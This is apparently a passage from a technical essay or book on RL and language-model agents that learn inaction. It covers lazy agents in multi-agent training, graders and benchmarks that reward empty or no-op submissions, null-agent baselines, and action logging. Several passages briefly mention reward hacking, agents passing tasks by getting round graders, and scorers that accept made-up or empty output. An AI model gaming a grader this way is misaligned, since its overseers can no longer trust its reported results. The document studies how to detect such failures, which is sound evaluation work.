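An agent can also get stuck on an action that loses reward every time. In *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games*, Kristensen and Burelli (2020) trained an agent to play Lily's Garden, where the player clears groups of coloured pieces from a board of up to 117 squares. Clicking an invalid square leaves the board unchanged and reduces the reward by 0.5.

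The agent improved for about 400,000 steps before its reward collapsed. By then its policy had very little randomness left, and it kept clicking the same invalid square. Each click produced the same observation, action and reward, so the training data filled up with identical samples. The penalty couldn't help because the data no longer contained a better action to compare with the bad one.

Kristensen and Burelli tried a larger bonus for randomness, which allowed longer training but did not reliably prevent the loop. Restarting the game after 100 steps worked much better. The algorithm collected 256 steps before each update, so a restart guaranteed that some of them came from a fresh board.

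Language-model agents can repeat themselves in much the same way. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained a small model to use tools while talking to simulated users. With ordinary GRPO, about 70% of the dialogues in one setting contained an exactly repeated tool call. According to the paper, nothing in the model's context records that a call has failed, so a policy with little randomness makes the same call again.

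### Simulated walkers that stood still

An older example shows that the trap doesn't depend on penalties or on the gradient of a softmax policy. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht trained simulated robots to walk. Their method tries small random changes to the policy's parameters in opposite directions, compares the returns, and moves the parameters in the directions that did better. The policies are deterministic, so the same state always produces the same action.

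Several of the standard walking tasks give a survival bonus on every step until the robot falls. The Humanoid, a model of a human body, gets 5 per step, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns it 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. With these bonuses, the search found policies that made the robots stand still for the whole episode.

Walking earns far more reward than standing: the best Humanoid policies that Mania and colleagues found averaged over 11,500 under the standard reward. But a robot that is learning to walk falls over. If it falls after 200 timesteps, it loses 4,000 in survival bonuses, more than a few clumsy steps forward can make up. Small changes to a standing policy therefore tend to reduce the return, even though a large enough change would more than double it. Mania and colleagues call the standing policies "likely local optima", but don't report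 how many runs produced them.

They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. They suggest that the bonus was probably there to help policies with random actions, which keep the robot moving whether or not it has learned to walk. The same bonus can leave a different training method stuck on inaction.

The bonus had also made some published results hard to interpret. Earlier work counted the Humanoid task as learned at a return of 2,500 or 5,280, but a robot that never took a step would easily pass the first threshold and come close to the second. Mania and colleagues used 6,000 instead.

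### Idle members of a team

When several agents share one reward, an agent can stop contributing while the others keep earning it. Suppose two agents look after the pump, and only one can attempt a repair at a time. The first succeeds 60% of the time and the second 5%. When the second attempts a repair instead of the first, the team's expected reward falls from +0.52 to −0.14. Even without a penalty, it would fall from 0.60 to 0.05. So the second agent learns to leave the repairs to the first, and never becomes good at them.

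In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on small grid games with a single team reward. When one controller learned to choose both agents' actions, it sometimes settled on policies in which only one agent was active, which they called the "lazy agent" problem. They suggest that once the first agent has a useful policy, the second agent's exploration gets in its way and lowers the team's reward. They compare this to a football team rewarded for goals, where the weaker player's shots usually turn out worse, so that player learns not to shoot.

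Their remedy gives each agent its own estimate of how much its actions are worth. The sum of the estimates has to predict the team's return:

$$Q(h^1,h^2,a^1,a^2) \approx \tilde{Q}_1(h^1,a^1) + \tilde{Q}_2(h^2,a^2)$$

Here h is what an agent has observed so far and a is its action. Training adjusts both terms using the team reward, and each agent then chooses the action with the highest value in its own term. This separates one agent's contribution from what its partner does.

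The method did much better than either a single controller or two agents learning independently from the team reward, but it did not always prevent laziness. In Fetch, a game where agents carry objects back to a drop-off point, the problem remained in a version with a single narrow corridor until the two agents shared network weights. Sharing weights makes whatever one agent learns available to the other, so neither can fall far behind. Adding a label for each agent's role allowed the pair to learn the task perfectly. Sunehag and colleagues ran each design ten times, but they report scores rather than how often each agent acted, so the evidence for laziness itself is less direct.

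### Language-model pairs in which one member does nothing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found laziness in ReMA, an existing system in which two agents take turns solving mathematics problems. One might expect turn-taking to make laziness rarer, since an empty contribution leaves the next agent with less to work from. In ReMA, a "meta-thinking" agent plans the work and a "reasoning" agent carries it out. Both are the same model with different instructions, and the only reward is for the final answer.

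After training, the reasoning agent often returned blank output or copied its partner, the planner. In one example, the pair had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner overlooked the second E and calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent first returned nothing, then repeated 2,520 as its final answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one contribution and recording how much its predictions for the next contribution changed. A small change means the blocked contribution hardly mattered. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. This measure can detect copied answers, which a count of blank outputs would miss.

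The change was much harder to see in accuracy, which fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% afterwards, a difference of three problems out of 500. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

#### The proposed cause

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns in the run. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in a successful two-turn run and 1/6 in a successful six-turn run. If the turns are otherwise similar, training reinforces an early choice three times as strongly when it leads to the shorter run. In the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied output were consistently shorter than the others, which fits this account.

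The account explains failed runs less well. Contrary to what Zhang and colleagues claim, their formula implies that training penalises a short failure more than a long one, because dividing by two leaves a larger penalty on each turn than dividing by six. The objective should therefore favour short successes and long failures, so whether it encourages laziness overall depends on how often the pair succeeds. The imbalance may well contribute, but it can't be the whole cause, because removing the division reduced the problem without eliminating it.

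#### The remedy, and the failed process reward

The full remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two rewards. The first is for influence on the next contribution, averaged over similar contributions from different runs to make the estimate more stable. As printed, the formula for influence gives a lower value when a contribution makes the next one more likely, so the sign is worth checking before use. The second is for restarting: the reasoning agent can discard its earlier work, and gains reward if this makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

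The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks for models of three sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | One agent, GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.70 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

With ReMA, two agents did worse than one at every model size. Dr. MAMR reversed this, and in the 7-billion-parameter model the reasoning agent's influence rose throughout training. Each part of Dr. MAMR seems to help. The full method scored 52.34 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The score fell to 50.58 without restarts, 47.85 with the division restored, and 45.31 without the reward for influence.

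Zhang and colleagues also tried a more obvious solution, a process reward, in which a second model scores every turn. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. Their formula suggests another explanation, because it adds each score to the ratio between a turn's new and old probabilities instead of to the turn's reward. GRPO stops reinforcing a turn in a successful run once this ratio exceeds a limit slightly above 1. A high score could push a good turn over the limit immediately, so training would no longer reinforce it but would still penalise turns in failed runs. If the code matches the formula, the collapse is weak evidence against process rewards in general.

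## Testing whether the score rewards doing nothing

Even without a penalty for acting, an agent can learn to do nothing if the grader passes it for doing so. The designer can easily check for this before training by running a script that does nothing, called a *null agent*, through the benchmark like any other agent. Its result is the *null-agent score*.

Suppose a test for the pump agent has 80 cases with healthy pumps and 20 with jammed valves. The agent passes a healthy case if it never attempts a repair, and a jammed case if it repairs the valve within five steps. A null agent that always waits scores 80%.

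### Null, constant and random agents

Two other kinds of scripted agent are worth running, a constant-action agent, which takes the same action at every step, and a random agent, which chooses each action by chance. Suppose both succeed about 5% of the time, as an untrained agent does. An agent that always attempts a repair fixes 23% of the jammed valves but fails every healthy case, so it scores 4.5%. An agent that attempts a repair on a random half of its steps scores 4.9%.

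Now suppose a trained agent scores 82%. That is far above the random agent's 4.9%, but only two points above the null agent's 80%. If an agent scores S and the null agent scores N, the share of all cases that the agent passes and the null agent fails is at least S − N and at most the smaller of S and 1 − N. Here the share is between 2% and 20%, so the agent may have repaired as few as two of the jammed valves or all 20. We therefore can't explain a score near the null agent's without looking at what the agent did.

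The random agent matters most when much of the score comes from the environment rather than the agent's choices. In the network attack game of Kunz and colleagues, for example, a random attacker scored not far below a trained one.

The baselines need the same scorer, time limit and interface as the trained agent. Mantravadi and colleagues found that the interface can greatly affect the score when they gave GPT-5.5 the same medical tools in two ways. It passed 78.7% of their corrected benchmark through the official interface, but only about 16% of the training tasks through the tool-calling interface they used for their own model. A null-agent score from one interface would be a poor baseline for a result from the other.

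If the agent can end the episode itself, the designer should run one null agent that waits until the time limit and another that ends the episode at once, since a time penalty or survival bonus affects them differently. It helps to calculate each baseline's training reward as well as its test score. The designer should also record which cases each baseline passes. A null agent should pass the no-action cases and fail the action-required ones, so any exception suggests a wrong label or a faulty grader.

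### What a constant-action agent can reveal

A language-model agent has too many possible actions to try each one, but a few fixed rules can serve the same purpose. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) used two such rules on ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent downloads trade records from a simulated service that often fails. In one experiment, the agent had eight requests for five pages, and its only important decision was whether to retry a failed page or skip it.

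One experiment compared a service whose faults became more frequent as the agent made progress with one whose fault rate stayed at the same average. In the first condition, the request budget also fell by three partway through. Three language models retrieved 4.6 to 8.7 percentage points fewer of the records in that condition, which might suggest they made worse decisions under pressure.

But a script that always retried lost 9.6 points, more than any of the models. The cut left the agent with five requests for five pages, so it lost one page per fault whether it retried or skipped. The drop came from the budget, and better decisions could not have prevented it.

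In the steady condition, where the agent had requests to spare, the choice did matter. Always skipping retrieved about 70% of the records, against a ceiling of about 83%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped seven pages over 20 episodes and retrieved 77.4%, while Llama 3.3 70B skipped one and retrieved 82.3%. The constant-action scores help interpret these results by showing how much the agent's choices could change the share of records retrieved.

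Zhang and colleagues recommend running such rules before an experiment. In an earlier version of theirs, retries were free and the models never skipped in 120 episodes. That version could not have measured how well the models chose between retrying and skipping, however many episodes it included.

### How MedAgentBench came to reward inaction

Mantravadi and colleagues ran a null agent on 600 tasks from the two versions of MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical orders. The agent finished immediately with an empty answer, without reading any patient's record, and passed 41.7% of the tasks. When they trained a language model with GRPO on the uncorrected benchmark, the model's pass rate on cases that required action fell to 0% within 200 steps.

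The grader credited inaction here, so the route to a no-op policy differs from the pump's. When a patient is healthy, runs that place no order pass and runs that place one fail, so GRPO reinforces doing nothing. When a patient needs an order that the model cannot yet write correctly, every run may fail, in which case training does little to favour ordering. Until the model learns to use the patient's results, what it learns from healthy patients also affects how it treats patients who need an order.

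Mantravadi and colleagues call inaction the dominant strategy, which is too strong, since an agent that handled both kinds of patient correctly would score far more than 41.7%. Inaction is simply much easier to learn. Suppose an agent can't tell the two kinds of case apart, and a share u of cases need no action. Doing nothing earns u on average. Ordering every time earns 1 with probability p on the action-required cases and loses 0.15, their penalty for a needless order, on the rest. Ordering is better only when

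$$p > \frac{1.15\,u}{1-u}$$

The agent would have to write the order correctly 82% of the time at u = 0.417, but only 11% of the time at the corrected benchmark's u = 0.089. Partial credit for a well-formed order, worth up to 0.25, lowers both thresholds by as much as 25 percentage points, so the first would still be 57% with the maximum partial credit.

The 0.20 penalty for finishing without using a tool does little to discourage inaction. An agent that does this on a case requiring no action still earns 0.80, and it can avoid the penalty altogether with a single irrelevant lookup. It isn't clear which of these terms applied in the runs that collapsed.

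The penalty for needless orders may even discourage necessary ones. Mantravadi and colleagues define it as applying to no-action cases, but they report a reward of −0.15 for ordering naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdose, with the wrong code for a patient who needs it. Looking something up and then finishing would incur no penalty. As with the pump, if success earns a reward of 1, ordering has the higher expected reward only when its chance of success is above 0.15/1.15, or 13%.

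The evidence for the collapse itself is thin. Mantravadi and colleagues report it without a training curve, and the figure they cite shows the balance of cases before and after their corrections. They also don't report how many runs collapsed. The null-agent score is much firmer evidence because anyone with the benchmark can reproduce it.

#### The corrected benchmark

Their corrected version, MedAgentBench-v3, has 508 tasks, and a null agent scores 8.9% on it. They labelled the tasks that an agent would pass by finishing silently, then capped no-action cases in each task type at the number of action-required cases. They also told the agent about previously undocumented formatting rules that the graders enforced.

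The remaining correction was to the grader for follow-up scans. The grader used the computer's current date, so when run in 2025 or 2026 it wrongly treated 4 of its 30 cases as requiring action. Making it always use a date in November 2023 solved this. Without the fix, a null agent's score could change from one year to the next even though the benchmark's files stayed the same.

Mantravadi and colleagues describe the result as having a 1:1 balance, but 463 tasks require action and only 45 do not. The cap removes surplus no-action cases but adds none where they are scarce. Eleven of the 20 task types, totalling 330 tasks, contain only cases that require action. An agent that wrote perfect orders but placed one for every patient would score 91.1%. The correction therefore replaced a bias towards inaction with one towards action, which testing an agent that always acts would have made obvious.

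The published counts are also hard to reconcile with the null agent's 41.7% pass rate. Each task type originally had 30 cases. If the cap removed only no-action cases, the original 600 tasks included 137 of them, or 22.8%. To pass 41.7% of the 600, the null agent must then have passed more than 100 cases that required action. Among the 300 newer tasks alone, the same reasoning gives 121 no-action cases, or 40.3%, so the 41.7% may really describe those tasks. With 22.8% no-action cases, the 82% threshold above would fall to 34%. A list of the tasks that the null agent passed would settle the question.

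#### Results by type of case

The table gives the pass rates on the corrected benchmark, with one attempt at each task.

| Agent | All 508 tasks | Action-required (463) | No-action (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1% | 76.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.2% | 61.3% | 71.1% |
| Mistral Large | 50.4% | 49.0% | 64.4% |
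| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.6% | 23.8% | 66.7% |
| Null agent | 8.9% | 0% | 100% |

Every model except GPT-4o did better on the no-action cases, and Mantravadi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are better at abstaining than at acting. But the no-action cases are easier to pass. An order needs the right treatment, dose, code and format, whereas the null agent passes every no-action case without reading anything. There are also only 45 no-action cases, so each one changes the pass rate by 2.2 points.

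Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest gap between the two columns, but it may not be the most passive model. The official interface rejected 443 of its 554 responses because they were in the wrong format, so its low score on action-required cases may reflect orders that it tried to place. The pass rates alone don't show which failures were rejected orders and which were decisions not to act.

Mantravadi and colleagues also subtract 8.9 points from every model's overall score. This is the lower bound S − N from the pump example, and it assumes the model passed every case the null agent passed. For GPT-4o it gives 65.3%, but the action-required cases that GPT-4o passed make up 68.1% of the benchmark. Reporting the two pass rates separately avoids this assumption.

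It is less clear whether the corrections solved the training problem. An 8-billion-parameter model passed 16.6% of held-out tasks before training with GRPO on the corrected benchmark and 18.2% afterwards. This run lasted 89 steps, while the original collapse took up to 200, and Mantravadi and colleagues don't break the result down by type of case. They inspected the trained model's runs on the naloxone tasks and found that it consistently tried to place orders, but with the wrong codes. So it had not stopped acting altogether, but we don't know how often it acted correctly across the benchmark.

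### Customer requests that the agent should refuse

τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer-service conversations about airline bookings and retail orders. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise that the rules forbid it. The null agent passes because it changes nothing, even though it hasn't looked up the ticket or read the rules.

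This follows from how τ-bench decides whether an agent has succeeded. It compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one that a reference sequence of tool calls would produce (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026, *A Matter of TASTE*). If the reference sequence only looks things up, the correct final database is the same as the initial one. τ-bench can also check the agent's actions and what it tells the customer, but most tasks leave these checks out of the main reward.

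The problem is much smaller in the retail tasks, where Zhang and colleagues found that an empty run passes 5 of 115 (4.3%). These are the tasks that require neither a database change nor a particular answer. A single null-agent score for the whole benchmark would hide the difference between the two domains.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the retail scorer by replaying a successful run. It gave the original run full marks, but gave zero when they corrupted one database change or replaced a required answer with a wrong one. The scorer is therefore good at detecting mistakes, but a null agent can still pass. Zhu and colleagues distinguish *outcome validity*, which means that a positive result indicates success at the task, from *task validity*, which means that an agent can complete the task only if it has the skill being tested. They treat the airline result as a failure of task validity,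 since the null agent succeeds without knowing the ticketing rules.

The GPT-4o agent's score, though lower than the null agent's, doesn't show that it was passive. By the formula above, the tasks that it passed and the null agent failed could make up anywhere from none to 35% of the total. It may have completed many of the possible requests while also granting some that it should have refused. The three-point difference could also easily be chance. When Zhang and colleagues reran one model on the same 15 retail tasks with the same settings, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867.

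#### Later versions of τ-bench

Keren and colleagues report that τ-Bench Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, corrects dozens of invalid tasks, but a null agent may still pass some tasks. They call a task valid if a program can check the result and the correct final state is consistent with the customer's instructions. A task in which the agent should refuse a request can meet both conditions even though the correct final state is an unchanged database. Anyone using the revised version should therefore run the null agent again, or at least count the tasks whose reference solution makes no changes.

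The null-agent score matters more when a benchmark is hard. Keren and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on existing τ-bench tasks, depending on the domain and other settings. Even if a null agent could score 0.38 on those tasks, the model must have passed many that the null agent failed. On their harder extension of the benchmark, the same model scored between 0.28 and 0.61, so a null agent that scored 0.38 there would beat the model's lowest scores.

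### Empty submissions that earn marks

Many benchmarks ask the agent to produce something, such as a summary or a working program. Every task in these benchmarks requires action, so the null agent should score zero.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an exception in WildClawBench, a benchmark of long practical tasks. An agent that had to summarise a book chapter read the file and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the submission as invalid, but the grader still gave it full marks.

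The grader would presumably have given the same marks to any empty submission, so the agent had not exploited anything. Shao and colleagues recommend awarding marks only to submissions that pass the validity check. This is one recorded run from a set they had already selected as suspicious, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a grader can fail a test that takes almost no effort to run.

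#### Empty, but in the right format

Testing a scorer with a completely blank submission can fail to show that it rewards doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues gave ComtradeBench's original scorer an empty data file with a neat description of its contents and a well-kept log. This submission scored 0.648 out of 1. Made-up records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones.

The scorer never compared the records with the true data. It gave marks for correctness if the number of rows matched the number the agent had reported, so an agent that produced no rows and reported zero would pass. It gave other marks if the agent's log included a reference to retrying after an error. A script with no language model averaged 96.8 out of 100, while two leading models averaged 97.5. That small gap alone should have prompted someone to check the scorer, although it was also partly due to the software around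 the models, which retried failed requests and removed duplicates automatically, leaving the models little to do.

Real agents produce this kind of submission. Zhang and colleagues changed the software so that the model had to make these decisions itself, then ran GPT-4o 30 times on a task about removing duplicates. It always began by requesting page 0, which didn't exist because the numbering started at 1. In 14 runs it then tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16 it repeated the invalid request between four and nine times, then submitted a correctly formatted file with no records, along with a log in which it explained that it could not fetch the data.

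Llama 3.3 70B also submitted empty files on these tasks. On the duplicates task, it averaged 0.523 under the original scorer but scored 0 when Zhang and colleagues compared its submissions with the true records. A designer should therefore test two empty submissions, one completely blank and one that satisfies every formatting rule.

#### Empty solutions as a routine control

Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, includes this test in its production process. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) studied its records of 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. These included 1,309 "nop" runs, which submit an empty solution to check that the grader rejects it. That is about two per scored task and less than 5% of all runs.

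The records also contain 1,605 "oracle" runs, which submit the task author's own solution and should pass. If the author's solution fails, the task may be impossible to pass. The empty solution is a control for the opposite mistake, a task that gives credit for inaction.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined the 125 tasks that no agent had passed honestly. In 14, the task author's own solution also failed, and in another 8, failures of the computing environment caused at least half of the unsuccessful attempts. They were studying whether the tasks were really difficult, but such tasks would also be harmful in training, because if every attempt fails, even a small penalty for acting makes doing nothing the best policy.

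Lue Chee Lip and colleagues point out that a failed nop run rules out only the simplest way of passing without solving the task. In 4 of the 125 tasks, they found evidence that an agent could pass only by getting round the grader. They don't report how many nop runs passed, so the records show that the control is practical but not how often it finds a fault.

Training can produce an inactive agent even if the null agent scores zero on the test. If every pump in the test had a jammed valve, the null agent would fail every case, but the penalty for failed attempts could still teach an untrained agent to wait. Catching this requires a separate calculation of the training reward.

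### Whether correct abstention deserves credit

One could object that a high null-agent score is not a problem. Mantravadi and colleagues themselves say that the score isn't caused by a bug in any single task and that many patients in MedAgentBench need no intervention. An agent that leaves these patients alone has done the right thing, as a doctor would have.

The objection is right about the individual no-action cases. Removing them would make the benchmark worse, because it would no longer penalise an agent that placed an order for every patient. The mistake is to average these cases with the rest and treat the result as a measure of skill.

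The average depends on the mix of cases as much as on the agent. In the pump test, the null agent scores 80% because 80 of the 100 pumps are healthy. If only 50 were healthy, the same agent would score 50%. Its *action recall*, the share of cases requiring action in which it acts correctly, is 0% in both tests.

A score that gives the two kinds of case equal weight can still reward doing nothing. On the corrected MedAgentBench, the null agent would then score 50%, since it passes all of one kind and none of the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score about 45%, although it completed nearly a quarter of the action-required tasks and the null agent completed none. Reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of case shows this difference.

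An overall rate can still be useful to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, if the test has the same mix of cases as the real work. But that rate alone doesn't show how the agent performs in cases that require action.

Deciding not to act is also different from doing nothing. An agent that reads the fare rules and tells the customer that the ticket can't be changed has done its job. The null agent on τ-bench leaves the customer without an answer, and would do the same if the ticket were refundable.

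## Recording and counting what the agent does

An auditor needs a record of a trained agent's actions to find out whether the agent earns its score by doing nothing.

### What to log at each step

For every step of every episode, the log should contain:

- the state before the action, or at least its type, such as "jammed valve" or "healthy pump"
- the action that the policy requested
- the action that the environment executed, with any error message
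- whether the state changed, and whether the agent saw anything new
- each term of the reward, as a separate number.

Each row also needs labels for the episode, the training seed and the saved version of the policy, so that the auditor can group the rows. Recording the type of state lets the auditor work out how often the agent acts when it should.

Recording the state at the wrong moment can badly distort the results. In their audit of the network-defence benchmark CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues measured the precision of a published defender called KEEP, meaning the share of its Restore actions that targeted machines the attacker had taken over. They first read the network's state from the same row as the action. Their software recorded that state after the step had run, when a successful Restore had already removed the attacker, so every successful Restore counted as a mistake. KEEP's precision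 was a fraction of 1%. When they used the state from one step earlier, it was 45.6%.

The reward terms need separate columns because a total doesn't show how much each term contributed. The reward tables in CAGE 4's documentation don't list its one-point penalty for a Restore, and the software combines the penalty with the other terms before reporting the reward. This penalty makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss. H-MARL Expert, the other published defender in the audit, scores 50.89 points higher than KEEP, and 40.3 of those points come from sending fewer Restores. Someone who saw only the totals would probably conclude that H-MARL protects the network much better.

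PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* also suggests tracking each reward term, since an agent may settle on whichever one is easiest to optimise. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) makes the reward terms one of the first things to check when training reward rises while test results fall.

### Requested and executed actions in CAGE 4

A Restore in CAGE 4 takes five steps. While an agent is busy, the simulator silently discards its new requests but still penalises it for each discarded Restore. The simulator's record shows "Sleep" until the first Restore finishes. The table compares an agent that requests a Restore at every step with one that requests it once and then waits.

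| Step | Repeating agent requests | Waiting agent requests | Simulator's record for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restore | Restore | Sleep |
| 2 | Restore | Sleep | Sleep |
| 3 | Restore | Sleep | Sleep |
| 4 | Restore | Sleep | Sleep |
| 5 | Restore | Sleep | Restore |
| Total charge | 5 | 1 | |

Counting requests gives five Restores for the repeating agent, although only one ran. Counting executed actions makes both agents appear idle 80% of the time when they were busy throughout, and it doesn't explain why one lost five points and the other lost one. A log needs both columns to show that the simulator discarded four requests.

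Rice and colleagues measured how often this happens by adding a simple supervising program to each defender. The program could see which machines the attacker had taken over and told the responsible agent to restore them, waiting at least 32 steps between instructions to the same agent. When it sent instructions without checking whether the agent was busy, KEEP's agents carried out 60.5% of them and H-MARL's carried out 35.8%. Most of the difference arose because H-MARL's agents were busy more often (52.9% of steps, compared with 38.5% for KEEP's).

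When the supervisor waited for the agent to be free, about 99% of its instructions ran on both defenders. Against an unusually destructive attacker, waiting raised the score by 172.7 points per episode on KEEP and 316.3 on H-MARL. Part of the gain came from the supervisor's timing, because before the change even a discarded instruction started the supervisor's 32-step pause.

Rice and colleagues compared a supervisor that sent its instructions in a burst with one that spread them out, before they noticed that many instructions never ran. Only 14.6 of the 77 instructions in the average burst ran, compared with 30.1 of 52.7 for the spread version. Spreading had seemed far more effective, with a gain of 8.3 points per instruction compared with 3.1. When both supervisors waited for free agents, the gains per executed instruction were close, at 11.2 and 13.3 points.

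Matching instructions to executions takes care when actions last several steps. Rice and colleagues count an instruction as executed only if the same agent completes the same action on the same machine at exactly the step when it should finish. They first tried a looser rule, but it also matched actions the agent had later chosen for itself, which inflated the shares by four or five percentage points.

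#### Reading other people's action counts

Counts of executed actions can make a busy agent look idle. Rice and colleagues discuss a language-model defender built by Castro and colleagues, who left "Sleep" out of its instructions so that it would stay active. In about a fifth of the 499 decisions examined from one episode, the model requested an analysis even though its output mentioned that it was still setting up a decoy. The simulator would have discarded these requests and recorded them as Sleep. Castro and colleagues' chart of action counts includes Sleep actions for KEEP, which can't choose Sleep, so the counts probably came from the simulator's record.

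Adding up the counts in a published table often shows what the table contains. Rice and colleagues did this for a defender with seven agents. The total was within half a percent of the number of agents times the number of steps, as it should be if the table records one executed action per agent per step. About 65% of the total, or 2,265 actions per episode, were Sleeps. Almost all of these were probably recorded while an agent was still carrying out an earlier action, rather than because the team was passive, since its other actions would have kept its agents busy for 2,257 further steps.

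### Building the histogram

The basic histogram has one bar per action and pools all the test episodes. A second plot should show the counts for each episode, since pooling can hide idle episodes. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) includes such a plot for an agent that steers aircraft along a route. Without a penalty for giving instructions, the agent gave an average of 113 per episode over 100 episodes. Many of them undid each other, as the agent kept switching between left and right. Neither histogram can show these reversals, so counting pairs of consecutive actions is also useful.

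A histogram that pools actions across agents and time steps does not show which agent took an action or when. In *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025), agents move towards landmarks by choosing left, right, up, down or "stay", and the paper suggests that the "stay" actions in its pooled histogram may be controlled idling as the agents finish. The histogram would look the same if one agent had never moved. Plotting "stay" by agent and by step number would distinguish the two explanations.

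Each training seed also needs its own plot. If nine training runs produce agents that wait 5% of the time and a tenth produces one that always waits, the average is 14.5%, which matches none of the agents. Changing only the seed can make a large difference. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from three seeds, the average scores ranged from −317 to −190.

The counts should exclude no-ops that the policy didn't choose. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) explains that many Atari set-ups begin each episode with a random number of no-ops, from 0 to 30, so that the games don't all start from the same position. If the agent made 100 choices and never waited, an average of 15 inserted no-ops would make it appear to wait 13% of the time. Logging only the actions that the policy requests avoids this error.

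#### Continuous actions

Some agents choose a number, such as how far to turn a valve, instead of an option from a list. The auditor divides the range of possible numbers into bins and reserves a narrow bin around zero for actions too small to have any effect. The environment should determine the width of that bin. If the valve doesn't respond to commands smaller than 0.05 in either direction, the near-zero bin runs from −0.05 to 0.05.

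Many of these policies output an average action and add random variation to it. Suppose the average is always zero and the variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only 8% of the actions then fall in the near-zero band, so the agent looks active 92% of the time, even though its average action doesn't turn the valve either way. Logging the average as well as the sampled action makes this visible. Where the environment limits actions to a fixed range, PyTorch recommends treating the limit as part of the environment. The requested action is then the value before limiting, and the executed action is the value after.

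#### Language-model agents

For a language-model agent, an action is usually a tool call, so the histogram should have a bar for each tool. It also needs separate bars for turns with no tool call, empty outputs and calls that the software can't read. In *Learning to Present*, the study of agents that make slide presentations, GPT OSS 120B finished only 15 of 48 presentations because it often failed to follow the required format. A histogram of only valid calls would omit these formatting failures.

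The log should also include each call's arguments. Without them, GPT-4o's repeated requests for a page that didn't exist, for example, would look like requests for different pages. A separate count of the episodes in which "finish" was the first call is also useful.

### Entropy and the share of no-ops

Researchers often summarise an action histogram by its Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. If the agent chooses action a with frequency p(a), the entropy is

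$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when the agent chooses equally among n actions. A pump agent that waits 90% of the time and attempts a repair 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits. An agent that attempts a repair 90% of the time and waits 10% has the same entropy. Entropy doesn't show whether an agent is idle or busy, because it depends only on the actions' frequencies and not on which action has which frequency.

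It also matters whether the entropy describes the choices in each situation or all the choices together. *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster, 2022) distinguishes a policy's average entropy over situations from its *batch-entropy*, the entropy of its average action probabilities over the whole test set. The table gives both for the first decision on each of 100 pumps, 20 of which have a jammed valve.

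| Policy | Share of waits | Average entropy by situation | Batch-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Always attempts a repair | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Repairs only jammed valves | 80% | 0 | 0.72 |
| Repairs only healthy pumps | 20% | 0 | 0.72 |

The average entropy is the same for the best policy and the one that never acts. Batch-entropy differs between those two, but it is the same for the best policy and its exact opposite. The share of waits differs in every row and needs no explanation, so it is usually the better number to report. But it doesn't show whether 80% is too high, which depends on how many pumps need a repair.

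Entropy is more useful as an early warning that an agent has stopped trying some of its actions. Dereventsov and colleagues trained two simple agents to label images of handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The agents learned in about the same time, and their reward curves showed no problem. But the batch-entropy of one agent, trained with a policy gradient method, dropped early and recovered only near the end. A histogram showed that the entropy was low because, for most of the training, the agent never chose the labels 2, 7 or 8.

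For a language model, the entropy on a training dashboard usually measures uncertainty over the next token, a word or part of a word. A model that calls the same tool at every turn but words its reasoning differently each time can have normal token entropy even though the entropy of its tool calls is 0.

### Checking the counts in PokeRL

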